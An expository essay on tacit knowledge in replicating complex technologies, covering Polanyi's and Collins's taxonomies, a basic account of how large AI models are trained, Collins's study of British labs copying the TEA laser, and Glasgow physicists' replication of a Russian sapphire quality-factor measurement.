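# Tacit knowledge in replicating complex technologies, from lasers and warheads to large AI models

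## What tacit knowledge is and how researchers detect it

Tacit knowledge is ability that passes between people through contact or practice and that nobody has fully written down, in some cases because nobody can. Explicit knowledge is set out in words, equations, drawings or computer code, which a stranger can store and copy without meeting the author. Sociologists and historians of technology use the distinction to explain why laboratories and governments that had the papers, the drawings or even a working specimen of a technology often could not make it work again until people who had done so helped them. For instance, the sociologist Harry Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that none of the British laboratories that set out to copy a new kind of laser in the 1970s succeeded from written sources alone.

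If replicating complex technologies generally requires tacit knowledge, a stolen blueprint is less useful than it seems, and a country can lose the ability to build a technology even when its records survive intact. Large AI models are a hard test of this idea because much of the know-how behind them already exists as software, which can be copied perfectly.

### What people know and cannot tell

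Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, brought the idea into the study of science. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts. She must know how to perform them, since she performs them, but she cannot list them and may be quite wrong about what they are. Polanyi attributed this to how she directs her attention. She attends to the ride and merely relies on the muscular acts. If she switched her whole attention to those acts, she could no longer ride properly, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

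According to Polanyi, recognition works the same way. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognized him only in a film that showed him walking. Fuchs could not have written down for the police what he relied on to recognize Gold.

Collins focuses less on the individual knower than on how knowledge passes between groups. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. The definition therefore includes both knowledge that is merely unspoken, which is the ordinary English sense of "tacit", and knowledge that resists being put into words, which is what Polanyi had in mind. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*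 (2010), Collins complained that this tension runs through the whole discussion. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to copy a technology, because people can, with effort, codify knowledge that is merely unwritten by turning it into documents, procedures or software. Economists still dispute how far codification can go.

### Five kinds, and four ways to routine

The 2001 paper sorts what an experimenter can pick up on a visit to a more successful laboratory into five kinds.

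- *Concealed knowledge* is the trick of the trade that its owner keeps back, or that a journal had no room to print. In Japanese pottery workshops the master guards his secrets and expects the apprentice to steal them by watching.
- *Mismatched salience* needs no secrecy. A difficult task has any number of features that might matter, and teacher and learner attend to different ones. A cook who has only ever used salted butter does not think to mention it in her recipe, and a reader who has only ever bought unsalted does not think to ask.
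- *Ostensive knowledge* takes pointing, showing or touching. One look into the bowl settles how stiff the egg whites should be; a paragraph about it probably doesn't.
- *Unrecognized knowledge* is a habit that works for reasons nobody has noticed. A baker leaves his dough on the shelf above the oven because the shelf is free, and the warmth makes it rise. His apprentice copies the habit and gets good bread, and neither of them knows that anything important has passed between them.
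- *Uncognized knowledge* is the sort that lets people speak their native language in well-formed sentences without knowing how they do it. Some philosophers expect science to spell such abilities out one day, and others think them uncognizable for good. Collins set the dispute aside, because in the meantime people acquire them only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

Collins described four ways that difficult procedures become easy. First, people meet and talk, and what one of them had hidden, overlooked or failed to describe becomes clear to both. Second, science advances: once somebody works out that the shelf was warm, a recipe can give a temperature. Third, a skill can spread by contact through a whole community while remaining as tacit as before, as a language does. Fourth, somebody can package the procedure as a "turnkey" device that requires little of its user, such as a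 bread machine.

These routes differ greatly for an outsider. An outsider can use the temperature or the bread machine without the baker, but can't acquire a skill that has merely become common among bakers that way, even though bakers find it just as routine. So when insiders call a technique easy, a newcomer should ask which route made it so.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins came to think that he had conflated different kinds of tacit knowledge in his earlier writings. His 2010 book classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit.

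Some knowledge stays tacit only because of how the people involved relate to one another. One of them may keep a secret or misjudge what the other needs to hear. This is relational tacit knowledge, which includes four of the five kinds from 2001: concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognized. Collins added another kind, knowledge that would cost too much to write down. For example, an old warehouseman can find any part in the store but could not list where everything is. His firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but may decide that it is cheaper to keep him. Any single piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, misjudged listeners and causes that science has not yet found.

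Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body. Polanyi worked out that to correct an imbalance of angle α at speed v, a cyclist must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Human reactions are too slow to apply this rule while riding. A machine with fast enough feedback could apply it, and Collins suggested that a person could too on a small asteroid, where a fall would take long enough for the rider to consult a booklet.

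Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people get it by living in one. For example, following the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" requires knowing how close is too close, which depends on the occasion. Any further rule for telling occasions apart would need another rule to apply it. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a physician's review of Collins's book, gives the example of a decision chart for diagnosing rashes. The chart helps only someone who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and only once a patient thinks the rash is bad enough to see a doctor, a threshold that varies between cultures. In 2010 Collins could foresee no way to make such knowledge explicit, but he did not call it impossible.

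The newer list divides the older list's uncognized knowledge between two categories: somatic, for knowledge that lies in the body and brain, and collective, for knowledge that lies in shared social life, such as language.

Stephen Turner disputes the scheme in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), arguing that Collins's evidence shows people interacting and gives no ground for a separate collective kind of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton questions whether anyone can be said to know a feature of a device if copiers reproduce it only because the original had it and nobody knows that it matters. This objection seems philosophically fair, and it applies most strongly to unrecognized knowledge. It matters less for the study of copying, since a group working from a description that omits the feature will fail whatever philosophers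 call the thing it lacked.

In practice, learners cannot tell which kind of tacit knowledge they lack. In his reply to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins observed that relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds until someone makes it explicit, because the learner has to spend time with someone who has it. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit should specify for whom and when. This is useful because knowledge that was tacit for a laboratory in one decade may be written in the manual in the next.

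### Two ways of detecting it

Since tacit knowledge leaves no text behind, researchers have to infer it, and they do so in two ways.

One way to detect tacit knowledge is to compare what experts can do with what they can say. Polanyi pointed to physicians, who learn to diagnose at the bedside and not from the textbook list of symptoms, and to taxonomists, who may need years of practice before they can place a new insect among the 800,000 species then known. He also cited an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked. Collins proposed a similar test for touch typists, who try to write out the rows of the keyboard from memory without looking. He types without looking at the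 keys, but had no idea where the letters were.

This method shows only that a particular person cannot state the rule. Somebody else may still find it, as Polanyi found the rule for the bicycle. Experts may also have reasons to insist that nobody could write their work down, as when a craftsman's job depends on being irreplaceable. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, draws attention to how people make strategic use of the blurred line between tacit and explicit knowledge.

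The other method, which applies to whole technologies, is to study failed attempts to copy a technology from documents alone. In his laser study, Collins found that scientists acquired the ability to build the device only through contact with someone who had already built one. They could not tell whether they had acquired it until they tried, and apparently similar contacts sometimes passed on the ability and sometimes did not. Collins argued that this makes sense if a crucial part of the ability is tacit.

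That is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on ruling out other explanations, and there are many. The sapphire paper itself acknowledges that a scientist may fail at an experiment for lack of the right equipment or specimens, or because of poor hand-eye coordination. Knowledge that can reach a learner through a book or another intermediary must be explicit, but success after personal contact doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. As Collins pointed out, people also learn explicit things faster from a teacher in the room. Visitors also bring spare parts, let slip secrets and reassure people who were about to give up. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions the conclusions that Collins drew from several of his examples.

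Before anyone credits a failed copy to missing tacit knowledge, then, these other explanations need an answer:

- Money: could the copiers pay for the plant, the staff and the failed attempts that the original makers paid for?
- Materials and equipment: did they have the same grade of material, the same components, instruments as good?
- Time: did they persist as long as the first makers had to? A physicist told Collins that nobody would believe a helium–neon laser could work who did not already know it, so much patience does it take to line one up. Knowing that a task is possible and roughly how much effort it takes, or hardness information for short, can decide whether a group goes on.
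- Documents: were the papers complete and honest, and did they describe the version that worked?
- Ordinary competence: did the copiers have the training that anyone in the trade would have?
- Purpose: did they want an exact copy, or did they alter the design on the way?
- The original: did it ever work as its makers claimed? With a disputed measurement this question can go round in a circle, which Collins calls the experimenters' regress. People judge the result by the quality of the experiment, and the quality of the experiment by its result. A device that plainly works or plainly doesn't is much better evidence.

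The strongest evidence that replication depends on tacit knowledge would be a group that had the money, the parts and good papers, tried hard and failed, then succeeded after working beside someone who contributed only experience. A group that succeeds from documents alone, without any such contact, is equally strong evidence against it. Success can also take different amounts of effort. Replication means making a device, measurement or model work again at another place or time, and it becomes closer to reinvention when the copiers have to solve the original problems again.

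Secrets complicate this test because Collins counts them as tacit, even though writing a secret down would fix a failure it caused. He admits that relational knowledge, which includes secrets, is "a ragbag category". Someone who asks whether documents can ever be enough should separate failures caused by secrets from those that no further documentation would have prevented.

### What goes into a large AI model

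The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic containing billions or more of adjustable numbers called model weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the arithmetic produces useful output.

Training a large AI model requires data, code and a cluster. Engineers gather text from web pages, books and computer programs, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training code defines the network's architecture (how its calculations fit together), feeds in the data and adjusts the weights. It also contains many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights. The cluster is a set of specialized chips, often many thousands, joined by a fast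 network. Chips and cables fail during a run that may last weeks or months, so the software regularly saves its progress and engineers restart from the last saved copy.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that follows, the penalty is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The code calculates how to change each weight to reduce the average penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages, together called post-training, shape behaviour and skills. Developers train the network using example answers for it to imitate, judgements about which of two answers is better, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

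A training recipe consists of the data mixture, architecture, settings and sequence of stages, and a training run is one execution of the recipe on a cluster. Full-size runs cost too much to repeat freely, so developers test recipes on small models first and have to judge which results will hold at full size.

Training a large model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model, and the file can be copied exactly. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training recipe and data are also public. A person cannot read the recipe from the weights. Replicating a large model can therefore mean copying a file, which takes no skill in training, or producing comparable weights from scratch with one's own data, code and cluster.

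## Building the TEA laser from published papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how British laboratories learned to build a new carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had invented. The laser was small and cheap enough for a university physics department, and its inventors had published papers about it, so anyone who wanted to build one seemed to have what they needed. Collins gave the laboratories false names and called the Canadian one Origin.

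### An even discharge at atmospheric pressure

In a gas laser, an energy source, usually an electric current, excites the molecules of a gas between mirrors. When light of the right wavelength passes through the excited molecules, they give off more light of the same kind. The mirrors reflect this light back and forth through the gas, and some of it leaves as a beam. A denser gas can deliver more power, so in the late 1960s many laboratories tried to run their lasers at higher pressure.

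The difficulty was keeping the current spread through the gas at high pressure. At very low pressure, a current spreads through a gas and excites all of it, as in a neon sign. Above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr), it usually collapses into an arc, a thin, bright channel that leaves most of the gas unexcited. When Origin announced its laser early in 1970, nobody else had got one to work above about half an atmosphere.

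Origin's scientists fired the current in pulses too short for an arc to build up. They also sent it across the laser rather than along its length, because a shorter gap needs a much lower voltage. This arrangement gave the device its name, the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. The first version, the "pin-bar" laser, was named after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" version, a preliminary discharge freed some electrons in the gas and triggered the main pulse. Both versions were running by the autumn of 1968, but military classification prevented publication for two years.

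Theory contributed little to either design. Others had assured the inventors, in writing and in person, that the principle could not work. The double discharge grew out of attempts to improve the pin-bar laser. The inventors replaced the pins with fins, suspected that the electric field had become too uniform, and added a row of trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had in mind. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how these lasers worked. So the people everyone else had to learn from could not have written a complete explanation, however willing they were.

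### Tracing the builders

In the summer of 1971, some months before TEA lasers went on sale, Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built one or was trying to. He used a snowball sample, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. This method can miss people whom nobody else knows, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications to the Science Research Council and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories, all of which he already had.

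His list had seven entries: a government defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon, one other government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed their scientists in depth and toured the laboratories, then held interviews at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

Harry Collins could usually tell who had built a working TEA laser because its infrared beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He had no such test when he turned to early gravitational-wave detectors, where he encountered the problem he called the experimenters' regress.

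Even so, a laser that had worked once might not work again on demand. One scientist told Collins that laboratories do not normally demonstrate their big lasers "because they don't work", except perhaps one day in five. The practical problems lasted for years. *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) describes an attempt to combine everything that people had learned about TEA lasers by 1974 into one that could do useful work.

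Shortage of money or equipment is unlikely to explain why competent laser physicists failed. A TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, most of which went on mirrors and on instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could make another in a few days, though a double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining.

### Papers, visits and telephone calls

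Most British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 about a "Plywood Laser", so called because one version had a plywood box for its gas chamber. They learned from the note that a laser could work at atmospheric pressure, but not how to build one. *Applied Physics Letters* published a fuller article that June, and about thirteen papers citing it then appeared each quarter.

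Nobody Collins had spoken to by 1974 had managed to build a TEA laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. Every laboratory in the study except Origin learned from another laboratory through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff.

He mapped twelve transfers of information that laboratories had used to build their early lasers. In four of them, someone had worked at the source laboratory for a time, for example as a visiting fellow or a student. The other eight required less contact. In eleven of the twelve cases, the two sides already had some connection, such as earlier exchanges about electronics or other lasers, or a mutual acquaintance. One North American laboratory got its introduction because one of its members had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory.

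Contact did not guarantee success either. Groups often failed after a visit and had to go back or telephone with more questions. One British group, which entered the field too late to be included in the sample, built what seemed to them an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, and they gave up without being able to explain why.

Collins later called this "a very clean result" in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018). He said that everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who had one, and that nobody whose laser would not work had done so. The 1974 paper supports the first claim better than the second, since it includes groups that visited a successful laboratory and still failed, at least for a while.

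### Inductance and electrodes

Visits could fail because the hosts did not know which features of their lasers mattered. A scientist at Origin told Collins that the success of another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. The scientist saw this only because of his previous experience. Inductance is a circuit's tendency to resist sudden changes in current, which matters in a device that depends on very short pulses.

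In the interview with Physics Today, Collins gave a simpler example, about the lead between the capacitor, which stores charge for the pulse, and the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so a builder working from one would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The lead would be too long, and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

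Some early builders kept the lead short only because the laser they were copying had a short one. Thornton had this example in mind when he made his objection in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Once somebody had identified the missing information, though, anyone could write "keep this lead short" on a circuit diagram. The example therefore shows that documents can unintentionally omit something essential, but not that the information was impossible to write down.

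Precise written information made the electrodes harder to build. The electrodes of one double discharge laser had to follow a curve known as a Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found such electrodes too difficult to make. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

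The equations gave the target shape for the electrodes but not how far a builder could safely depart from it. Someone who had filed a pair by hand could have explained this in a sentence, but nobody who needed to know was talking to him. Rivalry between British laboratories therefore accounts for much of the failure to pass this knowledge on.

Some authors tried to write everything down. An article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* described how to build a double discharge laser, with scale drawings, mechanical and electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, directions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory decided to build a laser from it, its members first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and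 to have a contractor machine them.

Collins did not know in 1974 how the attempt would end, and the telephone call had already spoiled it as a test of documents alone. In a later passage, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that scientists who used only published papers failed, and that some of these papers gave machining instructions and part numbers. The 1974 study cannot support so strong a claim, because the only attempt it describes with such a detailed paper was unfinished and had already involved a conversation with the authors.

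### What scientists kept back

Authors deliberately left some know-how out of their papers. Collins concluded that they wrote at least the early articles almost solely to claim priority, and some of his respondents thought those articles more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin told him that a published article always gives enough to show that its authors have done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full scientific articles but leave something out.

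Scientists also withheld information face to face. Nobody reported being refused a visit, and nearly everybody claimed to welcome visitors, but some hosts showed only part of their apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing. This seemed open but revealed little, because visitors don't know which questions to ask. One scientist said that he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted to this tactic only after Collins asked them detailed technical questions.

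The British universities mostly avoided helping each other. Competition explains this better than ignorance does. Several laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, eight had not heard of each other's work on the TEA laser. But when Collins told scientists who else was working on it, they arranged no new contacts, and when he later passed news of usable progress from one laboratory to another, the second did not follow it up. Grimbledon was so far advanced and well equipped that it had little to fear from the universities, and it became the main source of help in Britain.

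Helping people took time, however, and Grimbledon grew less accessible as the enquiries multiplied. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a full year. Know-how that spreads by contact takes up the time of the few people who have it, whereas a thousand people can read the same article without taking up any more of its author's time.

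A visitor who went home and failed to build a working laser could not easily tell whether his hosts had hidden the important detail or had never noticed it. The published account lets an outsider distinguish some of these cases. Deliberate withholding probably explains many of the gaps in the early articles, which more candid authors could have filled. It cannot explain the missing detail about the transformer, a case of what Collins later called unrecognized knowledge, or the contradictory theories at the source laboratory.

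Laboratories that could not learn to build the laser could eventually buy one. Two Canadian firms acquired patent rights to versions of it, along with engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the inventors. By 1974 they had sold one laser to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own.

### Middlemen and second attempts

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for failures to learn from a middleman. Two of the scientists Collins interviewed described failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. Every laboratory that successfully passed on the skill had already made a TEA laser work. In *Changing Order*, Collins reported more generally that no scientist succeeded with an informant who had not built the device. He added that even an informant who had built one, and who seemed to hide nothing, was unlikely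 to pass on the ability without extended contact.

A careful middleman could have relayed the necessary knowledge if it had consisted only of facts, so Collins inferred that it could not be separated from the person who had it. A simpler explanation is that someone who has never built a laser does not know which details matter or what to try next when the copy fails. An experienced builder knows both, and may be able to put them into words. Both explanations imply that a middleman is a poor substitute for an experienced builder, but two failed attempts are not much evidence for choosing between them.

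Collins also followed a scientist who had built one working laser and wanted to build a second. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, this was surprisingly difficult, even though he had explicit instructions. Secrecy between laboratories cannot explain the difficulty. The case also complicates the estimate that an experienced builder could make another pin-bar laser in a few days, and it suggests that a person may not know what made his first success possible.

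### Whether papers could have been enough

The study covers one device and seven British laboratories, and it depends heavily on scientists' memories of how they had learned. Collins warned in the same paper that scientists often forget where their ideas came from. He also chose the case because it suited his argument. The field was new, so physicists would not have picked up the relevant skills as students, and the work was experimental, so much of the skill showed in visible apparatus. He called his sample untypical of science for these reasons. He said in Fetz and Collins that he was interested in learning by contact before he had heard of tacit knowledge, a term a referee suggested to him.

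Another problem is that help was available. A group that got stuck with a paper could telephone its authors or visit Grimbledon, and a sensible group would do so long before it had tried everything it could alone. No group succeeded from papers alone, but this may be partly because groups seldom needed to keep trying without help. A group that could get no help might have taken longer and still succeeded.

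Collins wrote in 1974 that nobody could categorically rule out a laboratory building a TEA laser from published sources, because scientists might reinvent it without reading the literature. Grimbledon and a laboratory in France had come close. They were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser, although they seem never to have thought of the simpler pin-bar design.

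## Repeating a Russian measurement for gravitational-wave detectors

Success is harder to recognize when repeating a measurement than when copying a laser, because the experimenter gets only a number and has to decide whether it is right. In the late 1990s, Collins followed such a case among physicists developing detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that accelerating masses give off according to general relativity. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang far longer than any Western laboratory could make them ring. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but none came close until the summer of 1999.

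### What the quality factor measures

The physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of interferometers. An interferometer splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down separate arms and compares them after mirrors reflect them back. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, puts the change in a four-kilometre arm at as little as 1/10,000 of the diameter of a proton.

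At that scale, heat makes the mirrors vibrate enough to affect the measurement. *Frequency and surface dependence of the mechanical loss in fused silica* describes this thermal motion as a fundamental limit on a detector's sensitivity, and relates how it spreads across frequencies to the friction inside the mirror. In a mirror with little internal friction, as in a good bell, most of the vibration stays close to a few pure tones, leaving less at the frequencies where a gravitational wave might appear.

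The quality factor, Q, puts a number on this. If a crystal vibrates at frequency f, and the amplitude takes a time τ to fall by a factor of e (about 2.72), then

Q = πfτ

The crystal makes fτ vibrations before its amplitude falls to 37 percent of the starting value, and Q is roughly three times that number. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the highest Q that the Moscow group claimed, 4 × 10⁸, gives a τ of about 53 minutes. The highest anyone else had achieved, about 5 × 10⁷, gives less than 7 minutes. Experimenters can calculate τ from part of the decay, so they don't have to wait that long. For a high-Q crystal, they recorded about 20 minutes, in which the amplitude would fall by roughly a third.

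Moscow's figure was eight times everyone else's, too large a gap to be random scatter. *High-sensitivity tool for studying phonon related mechanical losses in low loss materials* (2007) describes a similar ringdown measurement as accurate to 10 to 20 percent.

The measurement is much more likely to come out too low than too high. A vibrating crystal loses energy through internal friction, but also through whatever holds it up and through the surrounding air, and these losses add:

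1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (everything else)

If the crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ and the experimenter measures 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the lost energy is being lost outside the crystal. Making the crystal ring for too long by accident is very hard, because energy would have to enter it at exactly its natural frequency. Faulty instruments could in principle produce a falsely high reading, and a cheat could put the wrong time scale on the chart.

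### Reasons to doubt Moscow

The Russian figures were consistent with the laws of physics, and errors in this measurement usually make the result too low. Braginsky was also well known among people who built interferometers, partly because Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, had promoted his work in the West for two decades.

Even so, some Western physicists were doubtful, and one told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". The Cold War and then the poverty of Russian science had kept the two communities apart, so Westerners could not easily tell a first-rate Russian group from a mediocre one. Braginsky had also disagreed in public with the famous American experimenter Robert Dicke over an unrelated result, and not every American thought Braginsky had won.

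The Russians may have had better crystals. Their early work on sapphire was connected with gyroscopes for guiding cruise missiles, and they apparently let Westerners keep thinking that they might have special crystals grown for the military. If they did have better crystals, the Western groups lacked a material, and more skill would not have made up for it.

### Two visits, the wrong crystal and a third visit

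In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards, a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q.

Checkhov left the Glasgow group a piece of Russian sapphire and assured them it could reach 10⁸. They worked on it for three weeks, trying 20 ways of suspending it and letting it ring several times in each at different air pressures. They never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them.

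Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The Glasgow group worked with him for 90 hours between one Sunday and the next, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first anyone had obtained in the West. They then got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. Later, a member of the group who had worked alongside Checkhov repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

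### Thread, clamp and pork fat

The experimenters hung the crystal, a cylinder 5 to 10 centimetres long, in a loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamped the loop's two ends above it. They pumped the air out of the chamber, set the crystal ringing with an electric field and switched the field off. A small laser interferometer then tracked the movement of one end face as the vibration died away. Most of the skill lay in keeping the crystal's energy from leaking out through the suspension.

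One way the crystal loses energy is by making its suspension resonate, which happens when their natural frequencies are close. The Glasgow group had used suspensions about as long as those planned for full-size detectors, while Checkhov made his as short as he could. A short string's natural frequencies lie further apart, so one is less likely to match the crystal's, and he wasted fewer set-ups. Glasgow had also been spending about two and a half hours pumping for each run to get a very good vacuum. Checkhov pumped for half as long, accepting a pressure ten or a hundred times higher for trial runs and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement.

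Collins classes the length of the suspension and the quality of the trial vacuum as concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or both. Journals have no room for the pressure in an exploratory run, and neither side had reason to think the other needed to hear about it. Both facts could have been stated in a sentence and sent by letter. A 1985 book by Braginsky, Mitrofanov and Panov even contains a drawing of a crystal on a very short loop, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic diagram whose proportions did not matter.

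People had also described in print how the clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, without cutting it. The Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov how much care this took, and that he would make tiny adjustments to the clamp again and again when the Q came out low. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, because nobody has precise words for how careful to be.

The Glasgow team had used steel piano wire for the loop. Checkhov brought a very fine Chinese silk thread, which the Russians had settled on after other silks gave lower Q values. Tungsten wire could improve the Q by another factor of two, but it needed polishing to the right degree and made clamping harder. The Glasgow team leader, whom Collins calls Donald, thought silk was more forgiving because it compresses in the clamp. The group therefore did most of its runs with silk and saved tungsten for the end.

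The thread also needed grease where it touched the crystal, to prevent friction. The 1985 book recommends a fatty film and suggests pork fat. The Glasgow physicists had been using Apiezon, a commercial grease, and changed to lard after watching Checkhov. He greased a thick Italian thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it to leave a faint ring of fat, then rehung the crystal with the fine silk sitting in the ring. Alternatively, he greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had better skin for this than others, and one notebook entry records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

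Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One experimenter Collins was watching blamed a slightly disappointing result on the band of grease, which he said had looked a bit thin. Collins sees three kinds of tacit knowledge in the thread and the grease: mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. The third applies because the Russians themselves were still finding out which parts of their procedure mattered.

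Experimenters eventually quantified some of this. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer* compares clean and greased suspensions and reports that a layer of grease raised the measured Q by 1.5 to 5.5 times. A reader can learn from this that grease is worth a great deal of trouble, but not what the right amount looks like. *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator* (2015) distinguished experiments by their suspension techniques when it compared published room-temperature results for sapphire.

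Donald thought that patience was the most important thing the Glasgow group had learned. Before Checkhov came, the group was tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes to one thing after another before he believed such a value. This lesson was less about technique than about how hard the measurement is, which is called hardness information. The group learned that the measurement is difficult and, like golf but unlike riding a bicycle, stays difficult after the first success.

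### How much the visits explain

The case comes close to showing that the measurement required tacit knowledge. A competent, well-equipped group with a book describing the method tried hard and failed, then succeeded after working beside someone who had done the measurement.

But Checkhov brought materials as well as experience. He brought the silk, which he could have posted, and in 1999 he brought a better crystal. The group made the 20 failed set-ups on a crystal that was worse than they had been told, so nobody knows how many failed because of the crystal rather than a lack of skill. The two weeks of contact in 1998 produced no high Q. Between then and June 1999 the group gained another week with Checkhov and a different crystal, and the account does not separate the effects of the two. The later measurements on American sapphire, especially the one at Stanford, are better evidence that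 the Glasgow physicists had acquired a skill they could use elsewhere.

An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result with a tungsten wire. Collins gives this half a sentence and says the group itself mentioned it only briefly. If its members had no help from Moscow, then contact was a quicker way to learn the measurement but not the only one. The date also weakens the argument from 20 years of Western failure, because two groups succeeded within weeks of each other and, as far as Collins's account shows, only one of them worked with Checkhov.

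Later findings about sapphire's drawbacks do not count against the original measurement. By the time Collins published his study in 2001, the Moscow group had found that sapphire also had less desirable properties, news that people in the field called "the Braginsky bombshell". LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, still kept sapphire in the baseline design of its advanced detector after that, with fused silica, a glass, in reserve. Willems and Busby at Caltech later reported very low losses in sapphire masses of the size that detectors need. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016) reports that detectors that work at room temperature do not use sapphire mirrors, because sapphire expands too much with heat, which causes another kind of loss. The Japanese detector KAGRA uses them at very low temperatures, where the problem is smaller.

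### Trust and the decision to keep trying

A group that cannot repeat a result must give up, experiment further, arrange a visit or announce publicly that it cannot confirm the result. How long it keeps trying depends on how sure it is that the result is real. Collins concludes that successful replication leads to trust, as everyone expects, but also that trust leads to successful replication.

The Glasgow physicists became convinced after a few days in Moscow, although they never saw a high-Q measurement there. They stayed convinced through the following months of failure, even after Checkhov admitted his mistake about the crystal. Collins remarks that if the claim were about something paranormal, people would almost take this sequence as disproof. When he pressed Donald to explain, Donald said that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't".

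Donald's fuller answer suggests that he had better grounds than that. Checkhov would propose a small change to the apparatus and the reading would improve, or he would warn that another change would make it worse and it did. These successful predictions gave the group evidence that he understood the apparatus, long before anyone in Glasgow measured a high Q. They could not prove the figure of 4 × 10⁸, but they made it reasonable to spend another week looking for it.

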